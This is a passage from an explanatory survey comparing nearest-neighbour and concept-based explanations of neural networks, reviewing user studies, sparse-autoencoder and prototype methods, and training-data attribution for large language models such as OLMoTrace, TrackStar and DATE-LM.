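Guessing would give 25%, so both kinds of explanation gave people useful information. The standard deviations of the scores were 22 to 30 percentage points, so with about 30 people in each group, a gap of five points between the two kinds could easily be due to chance.

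The design also favoured concepts in two ways. The researchers used only images for which the correct concept labels would lead to the network's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would score 100%. The interface also calculated the predictions from the concepts people marked, so the accuracy figures for concepts mostly measure how well people spot objects. People who saw examples had to make the judgement themselves, and they were faster than people who used concepts.

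The result doesn't settle whether neighbours or concept vectors work better, because the study tested neither. Its examples were images to which the network gave the label in question, rather than the images closest to the query. Its concepts were yes-or-no labels in a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, not directions in the network's representation.

People's preferences don't settle the question either, because an explanation can feel natural without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention earlier work in which participants preferred concepts to both heat maps and examples because concepts resembled human reasoning. Another study found that people preferred examples to heat maps.

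### Finding what a model relies on

A developer may want to know whether a network uses the object in a photograph or a caption printed beneath it. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that 50 people tried to tell two such networks apart. With heat maps, 52% chose correctly, about the same as guessing, but with TCAV scores they almost always chose correctly.

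This is an easy test for TCAV because someone had already chosen "caption" and "cab" as the concepts to measure, so participants only had to see which one scored higher. A developer who doesn't suspect that the model relies on the caption has no reason to measure it.

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) set a harder test. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are made of blocks and differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also linked the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks to the class, so that a network could learn to use them. The background and the animals' posture were unrelated to the class.

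Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline showed 50 images sorted into five columns by the network's score, from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other.
- The counterfactual display showed how an image would have to change for its score to rise or fall. The researchers moved the representation along the class's weight vector, then used an invertible network to turn the result back into a picture.
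- The concept display showed example images for concepts found by matrix factorisation, with the relevant regions highlighted.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers analysed 192 after removing those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. Guessing would give 50%:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Discovered concepts |
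|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw the concepts did worse than chance, so the concepts misled them. Four-fifths of them thought the irrelevant background mattered. Their written answers suggest that the highlighting confused them. One participant expected the display to highlight only the legs and spine if leg position mattered, but it always highlighted at least the whole animal. Others couldn't tell whether a highlighted region mattered for its colour, its shape or its rotation.

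This is strong evidence against that display, but much weaker evidence against concept-basis explanations in general. The concepts had no names, so participants had to guess what the images in each row had in common, just as they would with nearest neighbours. The display also didn't show how much each concept contributed to the score. Even the five concepts most closely related to the score had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with it. A list of named concepts and their contributions might have worked better.

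The sorted images show how the model's output varies across many inputs. They aren't nearest neighbours either, because a neighbour search returns a few images close to one input. The success of the sorted images supports showing people a range of examples with the network's scores, which is easier than explaining its representation.

Counterfactuals and sorted images did about equally well overall. The counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to spot, but they also changed the background slightly, which some participants took as evidence that the background mattered.

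The correct answers also depended on how the researchers defined relevance. Changing the block shape altered 3.9% of predictions, and bending the animal altered 3.6%. The researchers counted shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant because changing the shape pushed the score in a consistent direction and bending did not. A participant who called bending relevant was therefore wrong, even though bending sometimes changed the prediction. This definition can't explain the poor result for concepts, since that group also did badly on leg position, by far the most important attribute.

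*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), a newer study, suggests that a clearer display could help. The researchers showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. The concept version was a bar chart of named bird parts and their importance, with a line through any part that wasn't visible. Sixteen participants still found the static version confusing. Six understood it better after editing the picture, for example by changing a wing's colour, and watching the bars change.

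Participants generally preferred a version that showed where a part was in the photograph when they pointed at its name. The study compared static displays with interactive ones, so it can't establish whether concepts or examples help people more. Because it used mock-ups, it also couldn't test whether people learn something true about a real network.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Sixt and colleagues told participants which five attributes to consider, but in practice a developer may not know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who has to approve a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag printed on some of the images.

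To study this problem, the researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious signal to one class in the training data: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if it then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class linked with the signal. A sound network reassigned fewer than 10%.

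They then compared explanations automatically, using three measures:

| Measure | What it compares | The question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal, and the explanation expected if only the signal mattered | Can the method confirm a suspected fault? |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of images without the signal | Would anything look wrong to someone who doesn't know about the signal? |
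| False alarm | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of images with the signal | Does the method blame a signal that the network ignores? |

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it didn't detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the regions of the hand that radiologists inspect, the scores for faulty and sound networks didn't differ significantly. The ordinary concepts therefore gave no clear warning, although this doesn't prove that the scores were the same. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, which often highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it.

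The training examples came from influence functions, not a nearest-neighbour search. For an image with the signal, the faulty network's most influential examples included more images with the same signal. This held for all three signals, including the blur, so the examples contained a clue. But to use it, someone had to choose an image with the signal and notice what the examples shared.

The examples could also be falsely reassuring. When the network was faulty, a larger share of the most influential examples belonged to the test image's own class. A higher share counts as a better result in Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test, but here it rose because the network had found a shortcut.

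The toy classifier shows why a missing concept is hard to notice. Suppose every training photograph of a zebra has a wildlife park's watermark, and the network has learned to add 2 to the score when the watermark is present. TCAV scores for stripes, body and grass wouldn't reveal this. A full decomposition of a watermarked photograph would put the extra 2 in the residual, which might make a careful developer suspicious. But if none of the developer's test photographs has a watermark, the residual won't reveal the problem either.

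Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants that the network might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
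|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network.

Even without a warning, the explanations helped somewhat. All three groups that saw explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, significantly below the 4 from people who saw none. For TCAV and the heat maps, this was also one point below the rating for the sound network. These explanations may have raised some doubts, but not enough for people to reject the network.

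The influential examples did worse by this standard. Their median rating was 3 for both sound and faulty networks, with or without a warning, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them find the fault. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a small difference. The result also may not apply to nearest neighbours, which tend to resemble the query more closely. Neighbours of a tagged image might make the tag more obvious, but this study didn't test that.

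### Feeling fairly treated

A person refused a loan may have no interest in checking the model. They may want to know whether the decision was fair, and several experiments have found that people dislike comparisons with similar cases. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) gave people descriptions of automated decisions, such as loan approvals and insurance prices, with four styles of explanation:

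- a similar past case and its outcome
- how strongly each of the person's details counted for or against them
- what change to those details would have altered the decision
- how people in the same demographic groups had fared

The style of explanation made a clear difference only when participants could compare several styles. Explanations that cited a similar case then tended to do worst. When each participant saw just one style, differences between the situations outweighed any effect of the explanation. People who receive a single explanation for a single decision may therefore care more about the decision itself than about how the company explains it.

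Dodge and colleagues' 2019 study of predicted reoffending tested the same four styles of explanation on about 160 people recruited online. Participants again rated the system as less fair when the explanation described similar cases. Explanations of the whole model, such as a list of how much each feature counted, could increase their confidence that the system was fair. But when a defendant's race affected the prediction, participants noticed the problem more easily if the explanation described what change would have reversed the prediction.

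The list of features is the closest of these styles to a concept-basis explanation, because it described terms in the sum that produced the score. The similar cases were not part of that sum, so people may have given low fairness ratings partly in reaction to a comparison that the model did not use.

If a system treats people unfairly, a good explanation should lower their opinion of it, so a higher fairness rating isn't necessarily better. A company that chose explanations by how fair they made its decisions seem could end up with the ones that best hide discrimination.

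## Can examples and concepts be combined in one explanation?

Many concept explanations already depend on examples. A sparse autoencoder or a matrix factorisation produces concept vectors without names. To name one, people usually rank a collection of images or texts by how strongly each activates the vector, look at the top few and write down what they share. This is much like a neighbour search, except that it finds the inputs farthest along a direction instead of those closest to a point. In both cases, the examples don't show which shared property matters.

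### When the top examples suggest the wrong name

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the name someone gives a neuron can depend on which collection of sentences they search. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT, treating each activation in the last layer as a neuron. They then listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what songs mean, the top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list on its own would have suggested a clear but different name.

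Other neurons behaved in the same way. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it:

| How the researchers chose the sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is the most worrying, because there is no reason to think BERT uses them as concepts. An obvious theme in a vector's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents that theme.

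For example, one direction in the toy classifier adds stripes and grass equally. In a collection of zoo photographs taken in bare enclosures, the top images for this direction are zebras, so it looks like "stripes". Among farm photographs with no striped animals, the top images are meadows, so it looks like "grass".

BERT's representations make the problem worse because the four collections occupy largely separate regions and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The farthest sentences in almost any direction may therefore come from one small cluster and share a topic. Some of these distant sentences resemble hubs. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the lists. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues excluded these outliers.

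They did find some directions with a more stable meaning. They divided each collection into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, then checked whether each word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. A developer could also write new sentences that fit the proposed name and check whether they activate the neuron.

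### Concepts as sets of examples

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build the dependence on examples into their definition of a concept. For them, a concept is a set of data points, so "striped" is the set of all the striped things in the data. Each vector in a sparse autoencoder also picks out a set, namely the inputs for which its amount is above zero. Naming the vector means finding a human concept whose set matches. They distinguish three standards for a match:

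- Detection requires every example of the concept to activate the vector, but other inputs may activate it too.
- Separation also requires that nothing else in the data activates it.
- Approximation requires the region that activates the vector to fit the concept closely even where there are no data.

In an autoencoder that uses ReLU, the inputs that activate a vector all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A single vector can therefore separate a concept only if such a boundary can. A group of vectors can do more if the developer counts an input as a match only when it activates all of them. Take the tiger, zebra, lion and cow at the corners of a square, where no straight line could separate the striped animals from the others. If x and y are an animal's coordinates, two amounts are enough:

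u₁ = ReLU(y − x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x − y + 1)

| Animal | Position | u₁ | u₂ | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | 3 | 0 | no |

Someone who named these vectors by their top examples would call them "cow" and "lion" and miss that together they identify the striped animals exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite dataset, some group of vectors can separate a concept if and only if the smallest convex shape (one without dents) around its examples contains no other data. The theorem does not show that training will find such vectors.

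They also tested trained autoencoders using the F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's examples that a vector finds with the share of the vector's matches that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In one autoencoder trained on representations of photographs, the best single vector for the tench, a fish, scored 0.446. Requiring five vectors to be active raised the score to 0.768.

A vector that detects a concept may also be active for other things, so the concept may be the wrong name for it. Suppose a vector is active for every tiger and every car. A search for vectors that detect tigers would return it, but its correct name is "tiger or car". Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective vector that was active for at least 70% of the words and word fragments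 beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these vectors closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out words and fragments, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

Treating concepts as sets makes such mismatches measurable but loses some distinctions. If every zebra in the data has a watermark and nothing else does, "zebra" and "watermarked" are the same set. The sets also record only whether a vector is active, not how much it contributes to a logit.

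### Neighbours with highlighted regions

Other researchers have deliberately combined examples with a decomposition of the prediction. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, add boxes to an ordinary neighbour explanation to show which parts of the two images match. For a convolutional network, their method has four steps:

1. Retrieve the 50 training images nearest to the query.
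2. Score each position in the query's last convolutional layer by its importance for the predicted class, and take the highest-scoring position.
3. Search the 50 images for the position with the most similar activations, ignoring any that score less than a fifth of the highest score in their own image.
4. Show the query and the matching image with a box around each position.

Class activation mapping scored best in their tests. In a network that averages over all positions just before its last layer, it splits the logit exactly into contributions from each position, not each property, so a box can't separate colour from shape.

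Kenny and colleagues describe the boxed training region as the place where the network learned the feature. To test this, they hid important regions in the training images, trained the network further and measured its accuracy on new images. In a version that divides images into small patches, hiding the important patches reduced accuracy on birds to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% for random patches. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%, even though the method hid about two-thirds of each image. The experiment shows that important regions matter when they are hidden throughout the training set, but not that the network learned a feature from the one region in the box. The network could probably have learned the same feature from other training images.

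They also ran a user trial in which 163 people saw 24 photographs that a network had labelled wrongly. Each photograph came with a nearest neighbour, and half of the neighbours had boxes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. The boxes had no consistent effect across all the photographs. The researchers then looked separately at ambiguous photographs, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". For four of these, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

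Kenny and colleagues conclude that the boxes help people judge ambiguous labels appropriately. People can reasonably be more forgiving of "lemon" when the picture contains lemons. But the evidence is weak, because they chose this group of photographs after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.036. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07. The trial also didn't test whether the boxes helped people predict the network's output.

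### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which compare a prediction with the way the network usually recognises the class. The method first computes how much each concept contributed to the network's prediction for each training image of the class. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that works backwards from the output, as DeepLIFT does. Each image's list of contributions is its concept profile.

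A class can have several typical profiles. For example, a network may recognise close-up flamingos differently from distant ones. PCX therefore fits a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes the profiles as overlapping clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which PCX illustrates with the closest training image. For a new image, PCX finds the most likely cluster and subtracts its centre from the image's profile. The differences show which concepts the network used more than usual (positive) or less (negative).

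In the toy case, zebras A and C have average contributions of 2.85 from stripes and 0.95 from body. Suppose the network also adds 2 for a watermark, and a watermarked horse gets 0.6 from stripes and 1.0 from body. Its score is 0.6 + 1.0 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.1, so the network labels it "zebra". Compared with the zebra average, stripes contribute 2.25 less and the watermark contributes 2 more. A plain list of neighbours wouldn't show either difference.

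Because PCX compares contributions, a property that the network ignores can't make two images seem different the way grass did for the toy query. However, PCX can only mark reliance on a watermark as unusual if most training images of zebras lack one, because that reliance is typical if they all have one.

A developer may still notice such a fault by looking at the prototypes themselves. Dreyer and colleagues found several faults in ImageNet's training data this way. The prototypes for "tiger cat" included tigers, and those for "passenger car" (a railway carriage) included buses. Other prototypes showed that networks had learned to associate cats with cartons, dogs with tennis balls and lynxes with fences. The ordinary concepts in Adebayo and colleagues' TCAV tests failed to reveal unsuspected faults of this kind.

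For simplicity, Dreyer and colleagues use single neurons as their concepts, which leaves no residual. But someone still has to name each neuron from its top examples, and in FaCT's user study, people found single channels much harder to interpret than concepts from a sparse autoencoder. The network also doesn't use the prototypes to make its prediction.

### Neighbours that someone generated to order

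*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) starts with named concepts, so they don't have to be named afterwards. An expert describes each concept in words, such as "white animal with black stripes", and the image generator Stable Diffusion produces pictures of it. The method runs these pictures and some random images through the existing network and stores their representations. It then finds a new image's nearest neighbours among these representations. If 5 of the 10 nearest are pictures of a concept, that concept scores 0.5. The user sees the network's label and a list of concepts marked as present or absent.

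With the names, viewers don't have to guess what the neighbours share, but the method still has the problems of ordinary distance. Suppose the generator produces a meadow at (0, 0, 2) and a striped animal on bare ground at (1, 1, 0). The toy query at (0.9, 1.0, 1.9) is 1.35 from the meadow and 1.90 from the striped animal. With k = 1, the explanation would be that the photograph shows a zebra because grass is present, although grass contributes nothing to the score.

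The concepts also have to split the same ten votes. In a study of wild bees, Chiaburu and colleagues reported a concept as present if it scored at least 0.4, so the method could report at most two concepts at once. This was enough for those bees, but it would be a serious limit for a task with more concepts.

They evaluated the method by comparing its scores with the concepts experts associate with each species or class. They report that it competes well with TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition, and can do better when classes are hard to tell apart. This comparison tests whether the concepts fit the animal, but not whether the network used them. For example, a network could recognise a bee by the flower it is sitting on, and the explanation "fuzzy orange" would still count as correct if the bee was orange.

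### A vote for each feature

COMiX, by contrast, makes the prediction from the examples it shows. Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, start with a B-cos network, the type that FaCT uses, and replace its final decision with a series of votes:

1. Find the training image whose whole representation is nearest to the query's, and take its label as a provisional label.
2. Choose the features (single activations) that are most informative about whether an image belongs to that class.
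3. For each chosen feature, find the training images with the closest values of that feature alone.
4. Predict the most common label among all these images.
5. Trace each feature back to the pixels, and show the matching regions of the query and the training images.

The matched images determine the final label once the method has chosen the features, so the explanation is largely sound. It also shows the evidence feature by feature, which an ordinary vote among whole images does not. This costs some accuracy in most cases. The table compares COMiX with the B-cos network and with an ordinary vote among its three nearest neighbours:

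| Dataset | B-cos network | Three neighbours | COMiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 79.2% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Pets | 89.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Cars | 86.5% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet | 77.8% | 75.2% | 74.3% |

Sivaprasad and colleagues claim that the explanation fully represents the decision. But the explanation can leave out the whole-image neighbour that supplies the provisional label, and that label determines which features get a vote. They also prove that two images with the same explanation must get the same prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label. One of their own examples breaks this assumption, since seven of the matched images show Bombay cats and one shows a boxer dog.

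The choice of features can also bring back the grass problem. In the toy training set, grass separates the horse from the two zebras perfectly, so it is as informative as stripes even though the network gives it no weight. The query's stripes value is closest to zebra A's, but its grass value is closest to horse B's. If COMiX used these two features with one neighbour each, the vote would be tied. The explanation would accurately describe COMiX's decision, but not the original network's.

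COMiX had mixed results in tests of how well it identifies the pixels that matter. When the researchers added pixels in order of importance, COMiX scored 0.74, and the best of six heat-map methods scored 0.49. When they deleted pixels, COMiX did slightly worse than all six. The heat-map scores came from an earlier paper, so differences between the experiments may have affected the comparison.

### Prototypes that define the concepts

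Concept bottleneck models make predictions from named concepts, but users can't easily see what the model counts as an example of each one. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make every concept score pass through a set of stored pictures. Their model works in four steps:

1. A separate network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face.
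2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and gives each prototype a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and more similar prototypes get more weight.
3. Each prototype has a probability for every concept. The model averages these using the weights, then rounds each result to yes or no.
4. A final classifier predicts the class from these answers alone.

Suppose a part of the toy query gives a weight of 0.8 to a zebra's flank and 0.2 to a horse's flank. If the probability for "striped" is 0.95 for the zebra's flank and 0.05 for the horse's, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the model predicts "striped".

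Halfway through training, the model replaces each learned prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. The developer can then print a table that shows each prototype's picture and concepts. One row for the face model pairs a patch of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". If a row pairs a picture of plain fur with "striped", the developer can correct or delete the row, and the change will apply to every later prediction.

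Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by giving a model wrong concept labels for 30% of the 3s and 4s in its training data. Some prototypes then had the wrong digit as their concept. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. These errors were easy to spot because anyone can tell whether a picture shows a 3.

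The prototypes cost little accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck model:

| Dataset | Concepts, ordinary bottleneck | Concepts, with prototypes | Final task, ordinary bottleneck | Final task, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |

Of these designs, this one comes closest to letting people check what a concept name means. Users don't have to infer the name from the examples, and the examples determine the concept score. The model also masks the rest of the image when it examines a part, so it can't use the hair to judge the colour of the lips.

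But a picture can't show why the model matches another image to it. If the picture of the zebra's flank includes a fence, the model may match it to other fences and report stripes. The bird model is more prone to this problem because its prototypes are whole photographs instead of parts. It also has 350 prototypes, which is a lot for anyone to check. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that adding prototypes can improve accuracy but makes the table harder to inspect, and they didn't test how well people find errors in it.

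How the concepts determine the predicted class can also remain unclear. The final classifier in these experiments was a small neural network, so the concepts' contributions didn't add up to the logit as they would with a weighted sum. The design allows a weighted sum in its place, but Colamonaco and colleagues don't report how accurate that version would be.

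## Do the two kinds of explanation work for large language models?

A large language model is also a classifier, but its classes are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and repeats. An answer of 450 tokens therefore consists of 450 predictions and has no single label.

Concept-basis explanations adapt fairly easily to large language models. The last step is usually still a weighted sum, so each token's logit can be split into contributions from individual concepts, and a developer can add up a concept's contributions over a sentence.

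Nearest-neighbour explanations are harder to adapt, because every position in the training text is an example, labelled with the token that comes next. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Storing a representation of 5,000 two-byte activations for every position would take about 46,000 terabytes. Many developers also keep their training text private.

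### Four ways to search the training text

Practical systems store one vector per passage or search the words directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses vectors for its language model, Steerling-8B. The system averages Steerling's representations over a chunk of output, and a small network translates the result into the vector space of a different model, which produced the vectors in the index. The system then looks for training chunks with similar vectors. Because the comparison uses the other model's space, a match does not guarantee that Steerling itself represents the chunks similarly. The paper calls the results a proxy for influence.

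Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search for exact matches instead. Their system works in four steps:

1. Find the longest spans of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of each span's tokens, and keep the spans with the smallest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 spans.
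3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each span.
4. Merge overlapping spans and rank the documents by the words they share with the prompt and answer.

The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Suppose the answer contains "cat sat down" and the closest entries are "cat ran off" and "cat sat on". The phrase belongs between them, so one lookup is enough to find that the longest match is "cat sat". The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

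OLMoTrace would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer, because the search doesn't use the model's weights. It would therefore fail Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test. In one example, a line in OLMo's solution to a competition problem, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, matched a training document exactly. The model may have memorised the line or worked it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the search as identifying memorised content, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

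Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but for snippets longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name broke up a match.

A looser search by word overlap can tolerate such changes. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

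The fourth approach uses gradients, as influence functions do. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TrackStar. It computes the gradient of the loss for each training passage, scales down components that are usually large, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and rescales it to length 1. It then returns the passages whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to the gradient for the answer. This is a nearest-neighbour search that compares gradients instead of representations. For 365 million passages, the index takes up 87 terabytes.

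### Do the passages that state a fact influence the answer?

*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a language model to produce a fact. But the benchmark it uses tests whether a method finds examples that express the fact, which may not be the ones that cause the model to produce it.

Chang and colleagues measured separately how well a method finds statements of a fact and how much the passages it finds influence the model. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text, and searched all of it for passages related to 5,415 facts. For the first measurement, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages the scores of all the facts. A fact scores 1 if the top passage states it, 1/2 if the first passage to state it comes second, and so on. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved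 passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten passages | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word overlap) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Gecko (embedding distance) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 points |
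| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

Word overlap was best at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had about two and a half times as much effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those known to state the fact had less effect (0.52 points) than those TrackStar retrieved (0.90 points).

A weakness of the influence test is that it measures what the finished model would learn from a passage, not what the model originally learned from it. A passage may have little effect now because the model has already learned the fact from it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly distinguishes the examples that influenced a model most from those it should train on next.

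The test also favours methods that compare gradients, since a small training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to a dot product of gradients. Even so, the plain dot product did poorly in the table. Without rescaling, it often ranked long, irrelevant passages highest because their gradients were large, much as it did with a few images in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments.

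Many of TrackStar's passages share a name with the question or suggest a plausible guess. When asked which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast page for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

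The passages can also show that an apparent error isn't one. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but the top passage described a Victoria Park in London.

### Removing the passages and retraining

Retraining a model without the retrieved passages tests their influence more directly, but repeating a large model's full training run takes too much computation. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore used fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and replaced some correct answers in the data with false ones. For example, they changed the origin of caciocavallo cheese from Italy to Canada. When asked where Pietro Ferrero died, a model fine-tuned on this data answered "Canada" instead of "Italy".

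The researchers took questions to which a model consistently gave the planted false answer. They removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each name involved, fine-tuned again and counted how often the false answers remained:

| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
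| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS (a variant of gradient cosine) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

Two methods can be equally good at finding relevant text but differ widely in how well they find text that affects a model's answers. On the largest model, representation similarity and gradient cosine found almost the same share of the relevant examples in their top 50 (62.5% and 62.6%). But removing gradient cosine's top ten nearly eliminated the false answers, while removing representation similarity's top ten left a fifth of them.

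The fall from 100% overstates the effect of every method, because the researchers chose questions that the model always got wrong in the planted way and, like Yadav and Chaudhuri, did not control for changes caused by retraining itself. The differences between methods are still informative, although some are small.

An older benchmark without planted errors gave a more extreme result. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50 and LESS found 3.6%. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it was correct 39.3% of the time without BM25's examples and 29.3% without LESS's.

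Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity found them almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 out of 1. When they added safe refusals of harmful requests, the score fell to 0.585. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The refusals resembled the unsafe examples in subject and style, so similarity couldn't separate safe from unsafe.

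Newer studies find the same difficulty with influence scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that top-ranked training examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property being studied. A text may rank highly because of something else that usually occurs with that property. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so only the documents that state a fact can be its source. Even so, it finds that repetition and distractors make attribution less accurate.

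Evidence is mixed on how well influence scores predict the effects of changing the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between its scores and the results of retraining. Its method makes two altered copies of a model, using gradient steps in opposite directions, and compares their losses on the training examples. The method can also explain open-ended text, whereas most of the tests above use short factual answers.

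### Concepts inside a language model

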